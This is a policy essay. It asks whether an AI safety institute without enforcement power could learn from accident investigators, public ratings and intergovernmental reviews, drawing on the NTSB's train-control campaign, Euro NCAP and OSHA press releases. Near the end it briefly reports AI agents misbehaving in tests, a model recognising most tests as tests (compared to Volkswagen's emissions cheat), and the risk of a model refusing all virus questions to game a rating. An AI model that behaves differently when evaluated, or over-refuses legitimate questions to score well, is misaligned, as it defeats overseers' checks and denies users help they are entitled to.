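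The Paris summit is the clearest example. Governments had commissioned the report and received it just before they met. It described risks from misuse and loss of control in detail, but the summit's declaration gave more attention to making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration, and Britain complained that it did not deal adequately with national security. This suggests that a shared summary of the evidence is not enough to set a summit's agenda.

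The report's use in lawmaking is easier to trace. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes's working group cited it as evidence of what frontier models might do, and several of the group's recommendations then became law in California. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it could support the claim that there was a problem, but Wiener needed someone else to turn the science into proposals specific enough for a bill.

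## What have accident investigators achieved without regulatory power?

Accident investigators have a long enough record to show what happens to advice over decades, whereas the first AI institutes opened only in 2023. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated aircraft, train, ship, road and pipeline accidents since 1967. It has issued more than 15,700 safety recommendations but cannot enforce any of them.

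The NTSB has only one of the four powers that distinguish regulators from advisory bodies, the power to compel access to evidence. Its investigators can inspect and test wreckage, examine records and subpoena witnesses, but they cannot ground an aircraft, fine a railway or order a manufacturer to change a design.

Congress put the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation, then made it fully independent in 1974 because an investigation may find fault with the department's own regulators. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight of its factory workers, and named weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a contributing cause. AISI is a directorate of a government department, so it is less independent of ministers.

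### From a crash to a closed recommendation

In September 2022 a small seaplane dived into the water near Mutiny Bay, in Washington State, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had allowed part of the tail's control system to unscrew in flight. The NTSB made recommendations to the American and Canadian regulators and to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. The company told mechanics to fit a new lock ring whenever they disassembled the part, rewrote its assembly instructions and warned operators about unapproved seals. In April 2026 the NTSB closed its three recommendations to the company. The NTSB's web page *Safety Recommendations*, which recounts the case, says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years.

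The NTSB can make recommendations before it finishes an investigation. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. That March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The final report, with 50 recommendations, came in January 2026.

The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 356 "safety actions" that companies and agencies took that year without a recommendation. For example, after a tram hit the end of the track at Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit approaching stations where the track ends from 15 to 5 miles per hour. These actions resemble the repairs that AI companies make after private reports, except that the NTSB counts them and describes some of them in public.

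*Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the transportation secretary to reply in writing within 90 days to a formal NTSB recommendation, stating whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The reply must include a timetable if the department accepts and reasons if it refuses. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. Manufacturers and railways have no duty to respond, so De Havilland Canada could have ignored the letter.

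The NTSB then judges whether the reply is acceptable and keeps the recommendation open until the recipient acts or the board gives up. Its staff reviewed 132 replies in 2025 and made 138 follow-up calls and emails. Since 2008 the department has also had to report to Congress every year on each open rail recommendation.

An agency can meet this duty and still do nothing. In 1980 a train derailed on badly worn rail in Muldraugh, Kentucky, and the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail regulator, to limit how far a rail can wear before a railway must replace it. The FRA set no limit. In 2021 another train derailed on worn rail near Joplin, Montana, killing three passengers, and the NTSB found that the limit it had proposed would have forced the railway to replace that rail. The NTSB repeated the recommendation in July 2023. A month later the FRA replied that it "welcomes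 and will consider all recommendations" that help to prevent accidents. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), journalists at the University of Maryland, reported that the NTSB's website showed no further reply by December 2025.

If a regulator won't act, the NTSB can appeal to Congress. In 2026 it published a comparison of two bills introduced after the Washington collision. The ROTOR Act would require aircraft in busy airspace to carry equipment that receives the positions of other aircraft, as the NTSB had recommended. The NTSB marked the ALERT Act as not requiring it. Legislators could see which bill followed the NTSB's advice, but they were free to choose the other.

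### What counts as accepted?

Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed, an impressive share for a body without enforcement power. The acceptance rate was also stable from 1988 to 2008, staying between 80.5% and 82.5%, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). But the current rate covers nearly sixty years, so one bad year barely affects it. If the NTSB had closed all of 2025's recommendations as unacceptable, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 81%.

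The rate also leaves out recommendations that are still open, which makes a slow regulator look better than it is.

| Recommendations | Carried out | Problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All those closed since 1967 | 82% of more than 13,000 | Leaves out open recommendations |
| All those closed in 2025 | 113 of 125 (90%) | Leaves out open recommendations |
| Those to the FRA closed in 2025 | 5 of 5 (100%) | Leaves out 38 open ones where the NTSB found the FRA's response unacceptable |
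| Those to the FRA issued from 2015 to 2024 | 5 of 81 (6%) | Treats unfinished work as a failure |

The last row is from Murphy and colleagues, who found that the FRA had the lowest rate of any regulator in the department. Some of the 81 recommendations were only a year or two old, so 6% is too harsh a measure of the FRA's record. The FRA said it was acting or planning to act on more than 70% of its 102 open recommendations, but some dated back to 1998. At the end of 2025, the department's agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations on which the NTSB considered their response unacceptable.

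"Accepted" means that the recipient has done what the NTSB asked, or something the board considers just as good, not that accidents have fallen. In 2024, for example, the NTSB asked the pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin encouraging companies to adopt safety management systems. The regulator issued it in March 2025, which fulfilled the request whether or not any company changed how it ran its pipelines. The NTSB said on its website in 2008 that it did not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations.

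The acceptance rate also gives every recommendation equal weight. A new sentence in a maintenance manual counts as much as a safety system for the national rail network, although companies are much more likely to agree to the manual change.

### Fifty years of positive train control

The rail safety system was positive train control (PTC), which automatically slows or stops a train if the driver is about to pass a stop signal, take a curve too fast or hit another train. Simpler versions are older than the NTSB. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railways, ordered 49 of them to install automatic stopping devices on about 5,000 miles of track.

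The NTSB's campaign began after a head-on collision between two commuter trains killed four people at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. In 1970 the board asked the FRA to study whether to require automatic control where passenger trains have to pass other trains. In 1990 it put the technology on its first "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements. By then, Murphy and colleagues report, 71 accidents that PTC could have prevented had killed 197 people. In 1997, after a collision in Maryland killed 11, the NTSB asked the FRA to require PTC on all track used by commuter and intercity passenger trains.

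The FRA's reasons for resisting were better than its critics sometimes admit. In 1998 it replied that the technology was expensive, and that if passenger railways cut services to pay for it, some travellers would switch to less safe forms of transport. In 2004 it told Congress that the costs exceeded the direct safety benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) gives the FRA's later estimates: more than $10 billion to install the system, $850 million a year to maintain it, and about $90 million a year in safety benefits. On those figures, maintenance alone would cost about nine times the value of the safety benefits. PTC also doesn't prevent trespassing or level-crossing deaths, which made up 95% of deaths on American railways in the decade to February 2016.

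The NTSB found that PTC would have prevented particular crashes, but it did not show that PTC was the best way to spend $10 billion on safety. A regulator has to consider both whether a measure would work and whether the money would be better spent on another one, and so does a minister who reads an AI institute's warning.

Several other serious accidents followed in 2004 and 2005, including one in South Carolina in which chlorine gas killed nine people. In October 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring PTC, but it had not become law by 12 September 2008. That day, a commuter train driver who was texting passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and his train hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. President George W. Bush signed the bill 34 days after the crash.

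When the Chatsworth crash was in the news in September 2008, the NTSB had been recommending a remedy for years, and Congress had a bill that already contained it. Belfer Center's *Positive Train Control*, a case study of the campaign, credits the crash with pushing Congress to pass the law. The NTSB's report on the crash can't have persuaded Congress, because the board did not adopt it until January 2010, but the board's earlier findings probably explain why Congress chose this remedy and could act within five weeks.

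The law gave railways until the end of 2015 to install PTC. Their main trade group sued the FRA over its rule and lobbied for more time. Two months before the deadline, Congress extended it to 2018, or to 2020 for railways that had installed the equipment but not finished testing it. In December 2017, a passenger train near DuPont, Washington, entered a stretch of track at about 80 miles per hour, where the limit was 30, and fell from a bridge. Three people died, and the NTSB found that PTC would have prevented the accident had the railway met the original deadline.

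In June 2018, positive train control (PTC) was running on 66% of the freight routes that needed it but only 2% of the passenger network. On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that PTC was in operation on all 57,536 required miles. Two weeks later the NTSB (2021) closed its last three key recommendations on PTC as "acceptable action". One of the three came from the 1996 Maryland collision, and it counts as a success in the acceptance rate in the same way as the recommendation on the seaplane's lock ring.

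### What did only the law do?

Some railways had adopted versions of the technology voluntarily. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, introduced automatic train control on its busiest route in 1991, and several freight companies were developing their own systems before 2008. But in 1993 the trade group and one large freight railway dropped their support for two early systems with "little or no public explanation", according to the FRA's 2004 report to Congress.

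The law made railways install PTC whether or not it was profitable. It also made them build systems that worked together, because American trains often run on other companies' track. Before 2008 the companies had designed their systems separately and had little reason to make them compatible. The NTSB could recommend a common system but couldn't make competitors pay for one.

Railways were already working on safety before Congress intervened. Main-line collisions fell from 244 in 1975 to 19 in 2015, when PTC was still far from complete. The head of the FRA credited better driver training, more disciplined operations and other changes (DiVito, 2021, *Railroads dramatically reduced collisions in decades leading up to PTC implementation*). Some of those changes may have followed NTSB recommendations, but collision totals can't show how many.

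The delay is better measured from 1997, when the NTSB asked for a binding rule. Railways finished the work 23 years later, 12 years after Congress had made it compulsory. Calling this "fifty years of delay" is also a little unfair, because in 1970 the board asked only for a study, and the radio and satellite equipment that railways eventually used did not yet exist in a practical form.

### Chemical accidents and coroners' reports

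The US Chemical Safety Board and the coroners of England and Wales also investigate and advise. Their legal powers are not obviously weaker than the NTSB's, but they have fewer resources to follow up on their advice.

| Investigator | Can it compel evidence? | Who has a legal duty to reply? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes | The transportation secretary | 90 days |
| Chemical Safety Board | Yes | The federal environment and workplace safety regulators | 180 days |
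| Coroners in England and Wales | Yes | Any person or organisation that receives a prevention report | 56 days |
| AISI | No | Nobody | None |

The Chemical Safety Board, which began work in 1998, investigates fires, explosions and toxic leaks at industrial sites but cannot issue fines or citations. The Spokesman-Review reports that the board's recommendations have informed rules at both the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. That is an achievement for an agency with a budget of about $14 million a year, although it is unclear from that account how much of each rule the regulators would have written anyway.

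In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the board by the end of September 2026. In its budget request, the board asked for no money and said that its work "duplicates substantial capabilities" of the two regulators. Their work does overlap to some extent, since all three may investigate the same explosion. But a regulator mainly asks whether a company broke the rules, and it has a conflict of interest if the rules were the problem. Congress made the NTSB independent for that reason.

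Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog* reported that several professionals in the industry the board investigates objected to closing it. They probably found the board easier to support because it explains accidents but can't punish anyone for them. Congress kept the board open with $14 million for the year, and the president signed the funding into law in January 2026.

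The next White House budget again proposed ending the Chemical Safety Board's funding. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that a chemical storage tank failed in Longview, Washington, on 26 May 2026, killing 11 people. The board was investigating the disaster while facing what OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, counted as the president's sixth attempt to defund it since 2017. Congress had preserved its funding before, but an investigator that has to justify its existence every year will find it hard to pursue a recommendation over twenty years.

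Coroners are judicial officers who investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to whoever has the power to reduce that risk, such as a hospital, a company or a minister. The coroner describes the concern but leaves the remedy to the recipient. In its reply, the recipient must say what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing.

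This duty to respond is stronger on paper than the one the NTSB relies on, because it covers private companies and has a shorter deadline, but there is no penalty for missing it. Researchers have repeatedly found that many published reports have no published reply. Some recipients may have sent replies that never reached the official website, so researchers can't tell exactly how many ignored the coroner. No national body checks whether recipients make the changes they promise. The NTSB has staff who chase and assess replies, while coroners have to move on to other investigations.

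### Why an AI institute's job is harder

An AI institute could copy much of this. It could number its recommendations, publish the responses and mark each response as acceptable or not, even if no law required anyone to respond. The public could then see which companies had not responded.

The NTSB's power to obtain evidence is harder for AISI to copy, because an AI company can decline to give AISI access to a model. A railway that withholds its records from the NTSB breaks the law, so the NTSB can criticise a company severely without risking its access to evidence from the next crash.

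Accident investigators also start with an accident that nobody disputes, so the argument is about its cause and what to do about it. When an AI institute warns of future harm, a company or minister can doubt the danger itself. Even with decades of deaths to cite, the NTSB could not persuade the rail regulator to require PTC.

Some AI failures resemble accidents, including the incident in AISI's own tests in July 2026. But a train crash is hard to hide, whereas a company may be the only one that knows its AI agents have misbehaved. Even the company may not know, as OpenAI didn't until Hugging Face reported the break-in. An AI accident investigator would first need a reliable way to learn about accidents, and proposals to make companies report them are meant to provide one.

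## What have public ratings and registers achieved?

Ratings and registers cover whole industries, so anyone can see which companies do worst, whereas accident investigators write to the few organisations that could have prevented a particular accident. Governments and independent testers have published ratings and registers for cars, water supplies, factories and surgeons, among others, and economists have tried to measure their effects. Some of these schemes probably led to large improvements, but at least one seems to have harmed the people it was meant to help.

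### Stars for cars

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began publishing crash-test results for individual car models in the late 1970s. It drove the cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, 5 more than the legal standard required, and measured the forces on the dummies inside. Few buyers could interpret those measurements, so in the 1990s the agency converted them into a rating of one to five stars.

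Europe followed in 1997 with Euro NCAP, a testing programme whose founding members included the British, Swedish and Dutch governments. At the time, the law required only one crash test, a frontal collision at 30 miles per hour without dummies, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP*. Nobody published the results of the legal tests, so buyers could not compare cars, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*.

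Euro NCAP first tested seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four, four other cars got two, and the Rover 100, a best-seller, got one. Its dashboard and steering column moved far enough to hit the dummy. Sales collapsed, and Rover withdrew the car six months after the results came out, according to evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*.

The Rover 100 illustrates the power of ratings, but the car was already vulnerable. Rover had based it on a design from the 1980s, as Auto Express' *How far has car safety come?* points out. Euro NCAP's results sheet (1997) shows that it also exceeded chest and abdominal injury limits that were soon to become law, so Rover had another reason to replace it. According to the same sheet, "a little improvement" would have earned the car a second star. The four rivals with two stars stayed on sale, so a simple scale can turn a small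 difference in safety into a large difference in sales.

Crash-test stars are useful only if they predict what happens in real crashes. Lie and Tingvall (2002) compared ratings with injuries in actual collisions between cars. For severe and fatal injuries, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, but for minor injuries there was no significant difference. Lie and Tingvall warned that the link might be weaker for individual models than for cars grouped by rating.

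This is good evidence that the stars measure safety, but not that they led carmakers to build safer cars. The AA credits Euro NCAP with helping to save more than 78,000 lives in Europe in its first 20 years, but the AA helped to found the programme, and laws, roads and medical care also changed over that period.

Buyers also care more about how well a car protects them and their passengers than about how well it protects pedestrians, who are strangers. In the first round of tests, no car got more than two stars for pedestrian protection. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined pedestrian protection with the protection of adults and children inside the car in one overall rating. A carmaker that wants five stars to show its customers now has to protect people outside the car too.

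Carmakers can also design for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body that insurers fund, began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The rating had made drivers safer, but it had improved protection mostly on the side that the institute measured.

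One overall score can also hide a serious fault. Euro NCAP's *MG 3 receives four stars* describes a car that got four stars out of five even though its seat failed in a frontal test, a failure the testers called rare and serious.

### Water customers who couldn't switch

Violations of drinking-water rules in the United States fell after utilities had to start telling customers about them, even though customers can rarely choose another supplier. Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1996 to require utilities to report each year on the contaminants in their water and any violations. The first reports covered 1998. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to customers. Smaller ones could publish it locally instead, and those serving 500 or fewer could provide it on request.

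In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared utilities that had to mail their reports with smaller ones that did not, before and after the rule took effect. This helped separate the rule's effect from other causes, such as better equipment, that would probably have reduced violations equally in both groups. Before 1998, the larger utilities averaged about one violation every two years. Having to mail the reports reduced their violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%, according to their summary in *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*.

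The main weakness of this comparison is that large and small utilities differ in other ways, and one state may not be typical. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) addressed some of this by studying utilities nationally and matching those of similar type and record on either side of each size threshold. Disclosure reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted at least four years. There was only weak evidence that mailing reports or putting them online achieved more than publishing them in a newspaper.

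It is not clear why the utilities improved. Bennear and Olmstead first suspected political pressure, because managers might expect angry customers to complain to elected officials. They doubted that managers had learned anything from the reports, since utilities already had to report violations to the state. With national data, Baker and colleagues found that a utility's response did not depend on its customers' income or politics, which made political pressure look less likely. They now think the best explanation is that compiling the report led managers to notice problems and change their procedures, although they could not test this directly.

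If they are right, a duty to publish can improve an organisation's behaviour even when few people read what it publishes. But the water utilities may have avoided detecting violations instead of preventing them, since earlier research had found utilities choosing their samples strategically for that purpose. Baker and colleagues did not check for this nationally, which would have meant going through paper records for more than 46,000 systems. They did check whether utilities had killed more bacteria by adding so much disinfectant that they broke the limits on its harmful by-products, and found no sign of it.

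Bennear and Olmstead concluded that disclosure "complements, but does not supplant" regulation. Every violation in the reports also breached a legal limit, so the study's results can't show what the reports would have achieved without the limits.

### One press release, 210 inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules in the United States. In 2016 it and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the workplaces they were responsible for. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. David Michaels, who headed the agency from 2009 to 2017, called this "regulation by shaming".

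*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA is more likely to publicise the first fine. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at nearby workplaces in the same sector, whose managers might have read about the case in a local newspaper or trade magazine.

The calculation has two steps, which a draft by Johnson (2017) sets out. Going over the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because regional offices did not follow the rule strictly. At workplaces within 5 kilometres, inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations on average. If the additional press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented

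0.45 / 0.26 ≈ 1.7 violations per inspection.

Without a press release, inspectors found an average of 2.36 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. The effect lasted for the three years Johnson studied and did not extend to other sectors. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection, such as those that killed a worker, also became rarer nearby.

Johnson's best-known result is that one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains the calculation. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA carried out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 kilometres and found about 30% fewer violations. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Dividing 30 by 48 and multiplying by 311 gives 194, close to the published figure, which presumably uses less rounded numbers. The 2017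 draft counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres and put the equivalent at "at least 40" inspections. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how far the effect reaches, but even the lower figure is impressive for something as inexpensive as a press release.

Edwin Foulke, who headed OSHA before Michaels, doubted the result because "too many variables" affect safety. Johnson's method addresses much of this objection, because those variables should be about the same just above and just below the $40,000 cutoff. When Johnson repeated the analysis with false cutoffs, the effect disappeared. Foulke also complained, more persuasively, that a company with many small violations and a modest fine got no press release, even if it was more dangerous than one that did.

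The study is weaker evidence for a body like AISI than it appears from its numbers, because OSHA can impose fines, which AISI cannot. The companies just below the cutoff had also received large fines, and all their neighbours knew an inspector could visit them. Johnson therefore measured what publicity adds to enforcement, not what it achieves alone.

How much this matters depends on what the neighbours feared. If they feared an OSHA inspection, an AI institute without enforcement powers could not produce the same effect. Johnson argues that they mainly feared their own workers. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that violations fell only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Neighbours also improved at least as much on rules that the press release had not mentioned. They would have had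 less reason to do so if they had taken it as a sign of what inspectors would check next. But strong unions may also be quicker to call in inspectors, so fear of OSHA could still explain part of the effect.

The policy costs little, but it is also easy to end. The first Trump administration discontinued it, according to Safety+Health. In February 2025, *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (Humber, 2025) noted that OSHA's website had carried no press releases since 16 January. A year later, OSHA's *News Releases* (2026) again included announcements about employers the agency had cited.

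### A register of pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory is the most famous American experiment in publishing information instead of setting limits. Congress created it in 1986, after disasters that included the deadly gas leak at Bhopal in India. Manufacturing plants with more than ten full-time employees must report how much of each listed chemical they release, if they make or use more than a threshold amount of it. The list had about 300 chemicals at first. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

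Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, and officials called the register a triumph. But nobody had tracked these releases before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that anyone reacted to the figures.

Investors seemed to react to the EPA's register of toxic emissions. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that when the EPA published the figures in June 1989, the share prices of reporting companies fell more than the market's general movement would predict. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most that day later reduced their emissions more than others in their industries. Together these results suggest that the register worked as intended, by costing polluting companies money and so leading them to cut their emissions.

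But Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found that earlier share-price studies had wrongly treated each company's loss as independent evidence. All the companies' figures came out on the same day. If a drop in the oil price that day lowered the shares of 50 oil companies, their losses would be one piece of evidence, not 50. Treating them as independent made chance movements look statistically significant. When Bui corrected for this among petroleum companies, the fall in share prices was no longer significant.

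Neighbours reacted even less, judging by house prices. *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2003) found that house prices in Massachusetts did not fall significantly when nearby plants' toxic releases were published, or rise significantly when releases fell. Both changes would be expected if people cared about toxic pollution. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 0.5%, even after large falls in releases. Releases also fell no more in communities better able to organise against a polluter.

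One explanation would be that residents already knew which plants were dirty, or had never heard of the figures. But the result was the same in communities with high newspaper readership, and when Bui and Mayer looked only at changes that residents would not have expected. They suspected that the public could not make sense of complex information about hazardous chemicals. Few people know whether 50,000 pounds of acetone is worse than 500 pounds of arsenic. (It isn't.)

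Bui found that oil refineries' toxic releases did fall substantially, but largely as a by-product of ordinary rules on other pollutants, because equipment that removes soot or sulphur also removes some toxic chemicals. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for toxic releases. Bui concluded that the register probably had most of its effect through state and local governments, which had the power to enforce rules and used the figures to regulate more strictly.

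Some of the reported fall may also not have happened. Companies supply the figures themselves, and Bui describes the data as "riddled with errors" and very difficult for the government to verify. For some chemicals, the EPA's own air monitors did not record falls as large as companies reported.

Even honest reports can mislead, because a plant has to report a chemical only if its use exceeds a threshold. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, examined this problem with data from Massachusetts. Suppose the threshold for a chemical is 10,000 pounds a year and a plant reduces its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900. It no longer has to report, so all its releases of that chemical disappear from the register, although its use fell by only 2%.

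### Restaurant grades that may not have prevented illness

For many years, the standard example of a successful rating was the hygiene grade in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that after the grades appeared in 1998, inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital cases of food poisoning fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

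Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with more data and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before the grades were introduced. As it faded, food poisoning in Los Angeles would have fallen even if restaurants had not cleaned their kitchens. Northern California had no such outbreak, so comparing the two regions made the grades look effective.

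Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, in an article of the same title, that illness in Los Angeles had still fallen significantly compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it had not fallen significantly compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Their critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the original data began in 1995, just after the outbreak peaked in 1994, and that adding two earlier years removed the effect.

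The critics are more convincing. Benefits could have spread to neighbouring counties, but then the original method could not have measured them. Jin and Leslie's other findings may still be right, since restaurants can earn higher inspection scores without any measurable change in illness. That would be a disappointing result for a policy meant to prevent illness.

Where posting grades is voluntary, customers may not learn much from a missing one. Maricopa County, in Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to have their grades posted online. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post, as economists would predict. But among restaurants with an A, those with the best results were less likely to post than the rest. They may have thought their reputation made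 posting unnecessary. If leading AI companies behaved the same way, a missing test result could mean either that the company was embarrassed by it or that it saw no need to publish it.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing how many patients died after heart bypass operations, by hospital and surgeon. They wanted to help patients choose between them and to encourage poor performers to improve. But a surgeon can lower their death rate by operating better or by refusing the patients most likely to die.

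If a surgeon operates on 90 patients with a 2% risk of dying and 10 with a 20% risk, the expected death rate is 3.8%. Turning away the 10 sickest patients lowers it to 2% without any improvement in the surgeon's skill. The states adjusted their figures for how ill each patient was, but surgeons can see signs of risk that no formula includes.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is more information better?*, used national records of elderly heart patients to compare New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country. Hospitals in the two states gave fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients, and used less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. They also operated on more relatively healthy patients. Treatment cost more overall, and results were worse, especially for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had reduced patients'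 welfare, "at least in the short run".

That qualification matters, because patients might benefit later if bad surgeons improved or stopped operating. But a later study of angioplasty, a less invasive way to open blocked arteries, found that the problem persisted. Hospitals in states that published results tended to treat fewer of the sickest patients, KFF Health News reported, and in Massachusetts the decline began after publication started in 2005. Karen Joynt, the cardiologist who led the study, wanted publication to continue with better adjustment for risk, so that hospitals would get credit for taking difficult cases.

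AI companies could respond to a badly designed rating in the same way. If an institute rated models only by how often they gave dangerous answers about viruses, a company could get a perfect score by making its model refuse every question about viruses, including those from doctors. A fair test would also count how many legitimate questions the model refused.

### Could an institute rate frontier models?

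The schemes differ most in how easy the measure is to understand, whether users can go elsewhere, and whether enforceable rules support the publicity.

| Scheme | Measure | Can users go elsewhere? | Are there enforceable rules too? | Best evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Stars | Yes | Yes, minimum standards | Stars predict severe injury; effect on car design unproven |
| Water reports | Violations of legal limits | Hardly ever | Yes | About a third fewer health violations |
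| OSHA press releases | One employer's violations and fine | Some workers can | Yes | 73% fewer violations nearby, but only where unions were strong |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of hundreds of chemicals | Only by moving house | Few on these releases, more on other pollutants | Reported releases fell 40%; cause disputed |
| Restaurant grades | A, B or C | Yes | Yes, health inspections | Higher inspection scores; effect on illness did not hold up |
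| Surgery report cards | Death rates | Sometimes | Not on death rates | Worse results for the sickest patients |

A clear measure seems to help but isn't enough, since the surgeons' death rates were clear too. The measure must be hard to improve without improving what people care about. Rating frontier models also requires deciding whether a higher score is better. More stars mean a safer car, but a model that scores higher on hacking is more useful to both defenders and criminals. The strength of a model's safeguards would be better to rate. AISI already measures how much effort its specialists need to break them, and more effort is clearly better.

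Comparing companies should be fairly easy. Only a handful build frontier models, many of their products do similar things, and institutes already run the same tests on several of them. Testers could buy access to products already on sale, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed, so a company could not block a bad rating by refusing to cooperate. They would see only the public version, but that is the one customers need to know about.

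Customers of AI companies also have a choice, at least when they first adopt a model, but the gravest risks fall on other people. Euro NCAP's combined rating suggests a partial solution. An institute could give one overall grade that covers both what customers want, such as protection against hijacking, and what other people need, such as resistance to misuse for biological weapons. A company that wanted a top grade to satisfy its customers would then have to do well on both. The grade would have to require a minimum score on each part, or a company could offset weak resistance to weapons misuse with strong protection against hijacking.

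Employees may be a more important audience than customers. Johnson found that publicity worked where workers had bargaining power, and AI researchers have a lot of it because companies compete to hire them. A published finding that embarrassed a company in front of its researchers might therefore have more effect than one that only its customers noticed, though nobody has tested this yet.

Frontier models most obviously fail to meet the last condition in the table. The strongest results come from schemes for water utilities and workplaces, in which companies were breaking enforceable rules. In Britain, no comparable rules apply to a frontier model with weak safeguards, so a poor rating would carry no threat of a fine. The Toxics Release Inventory is the closest test of publishing information without directly limiting what companies do, and its effect is the most disputed. An AI rating could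 still do better, because a letter or a star is much easier to understand than a list of chemicals.

Ratings of AI would also need to change faster than ratings of cars. Carmakers take years to redesign a car around a crash test, whereas an AI company can train a new model on similar tasks within months. Some products can also detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars reduced pollution only during official emissions tests. An AI model may do something similar without anyone intending it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised most of AISI's tests as tests. An institute that published ratings would therefore have to keep some tests secret, replace them often, and check its results against how models behave in ordinary use, much as Lie and Tingvall checked cars' star ratings against real crashes.

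## What have scientific assessments and reviews between states achieved?

No authority can order a sovereign state to cut its emissions or police its banks. A government that wants other governments to act usually has to rely on evidence, persuasion and whatever treaties they will sign, much like an AI institute dealing with a company. Governments have tried this with ozone, climate change and money laundering, with very different results. The American campaign against smoking, which is older than all three efforts, took place within one country but also began with a non-binding report.

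### Smoking: one report, then decades of laws

On 11 January 1964 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General, released a report on smoking by a committee of experts. The committee reviewed more than 7,000 articles. It concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and probably in women, according to the CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*. It also called for "appropriate remedial action" but, as the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* points out, did not say what the action should be.

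Congress acted within two years, though weakly. In 1965 it required a health warning on every cigarette packet. The Federal Trade Commission had also planned to require warnings in advertisements, but the same law barred it from doing so for several years. Cigarette advertisements stayed on television and radio until January 1971. The journalist Stobbe recounts how higher taxes and restrictions on where people could smoke followed over the next decades.

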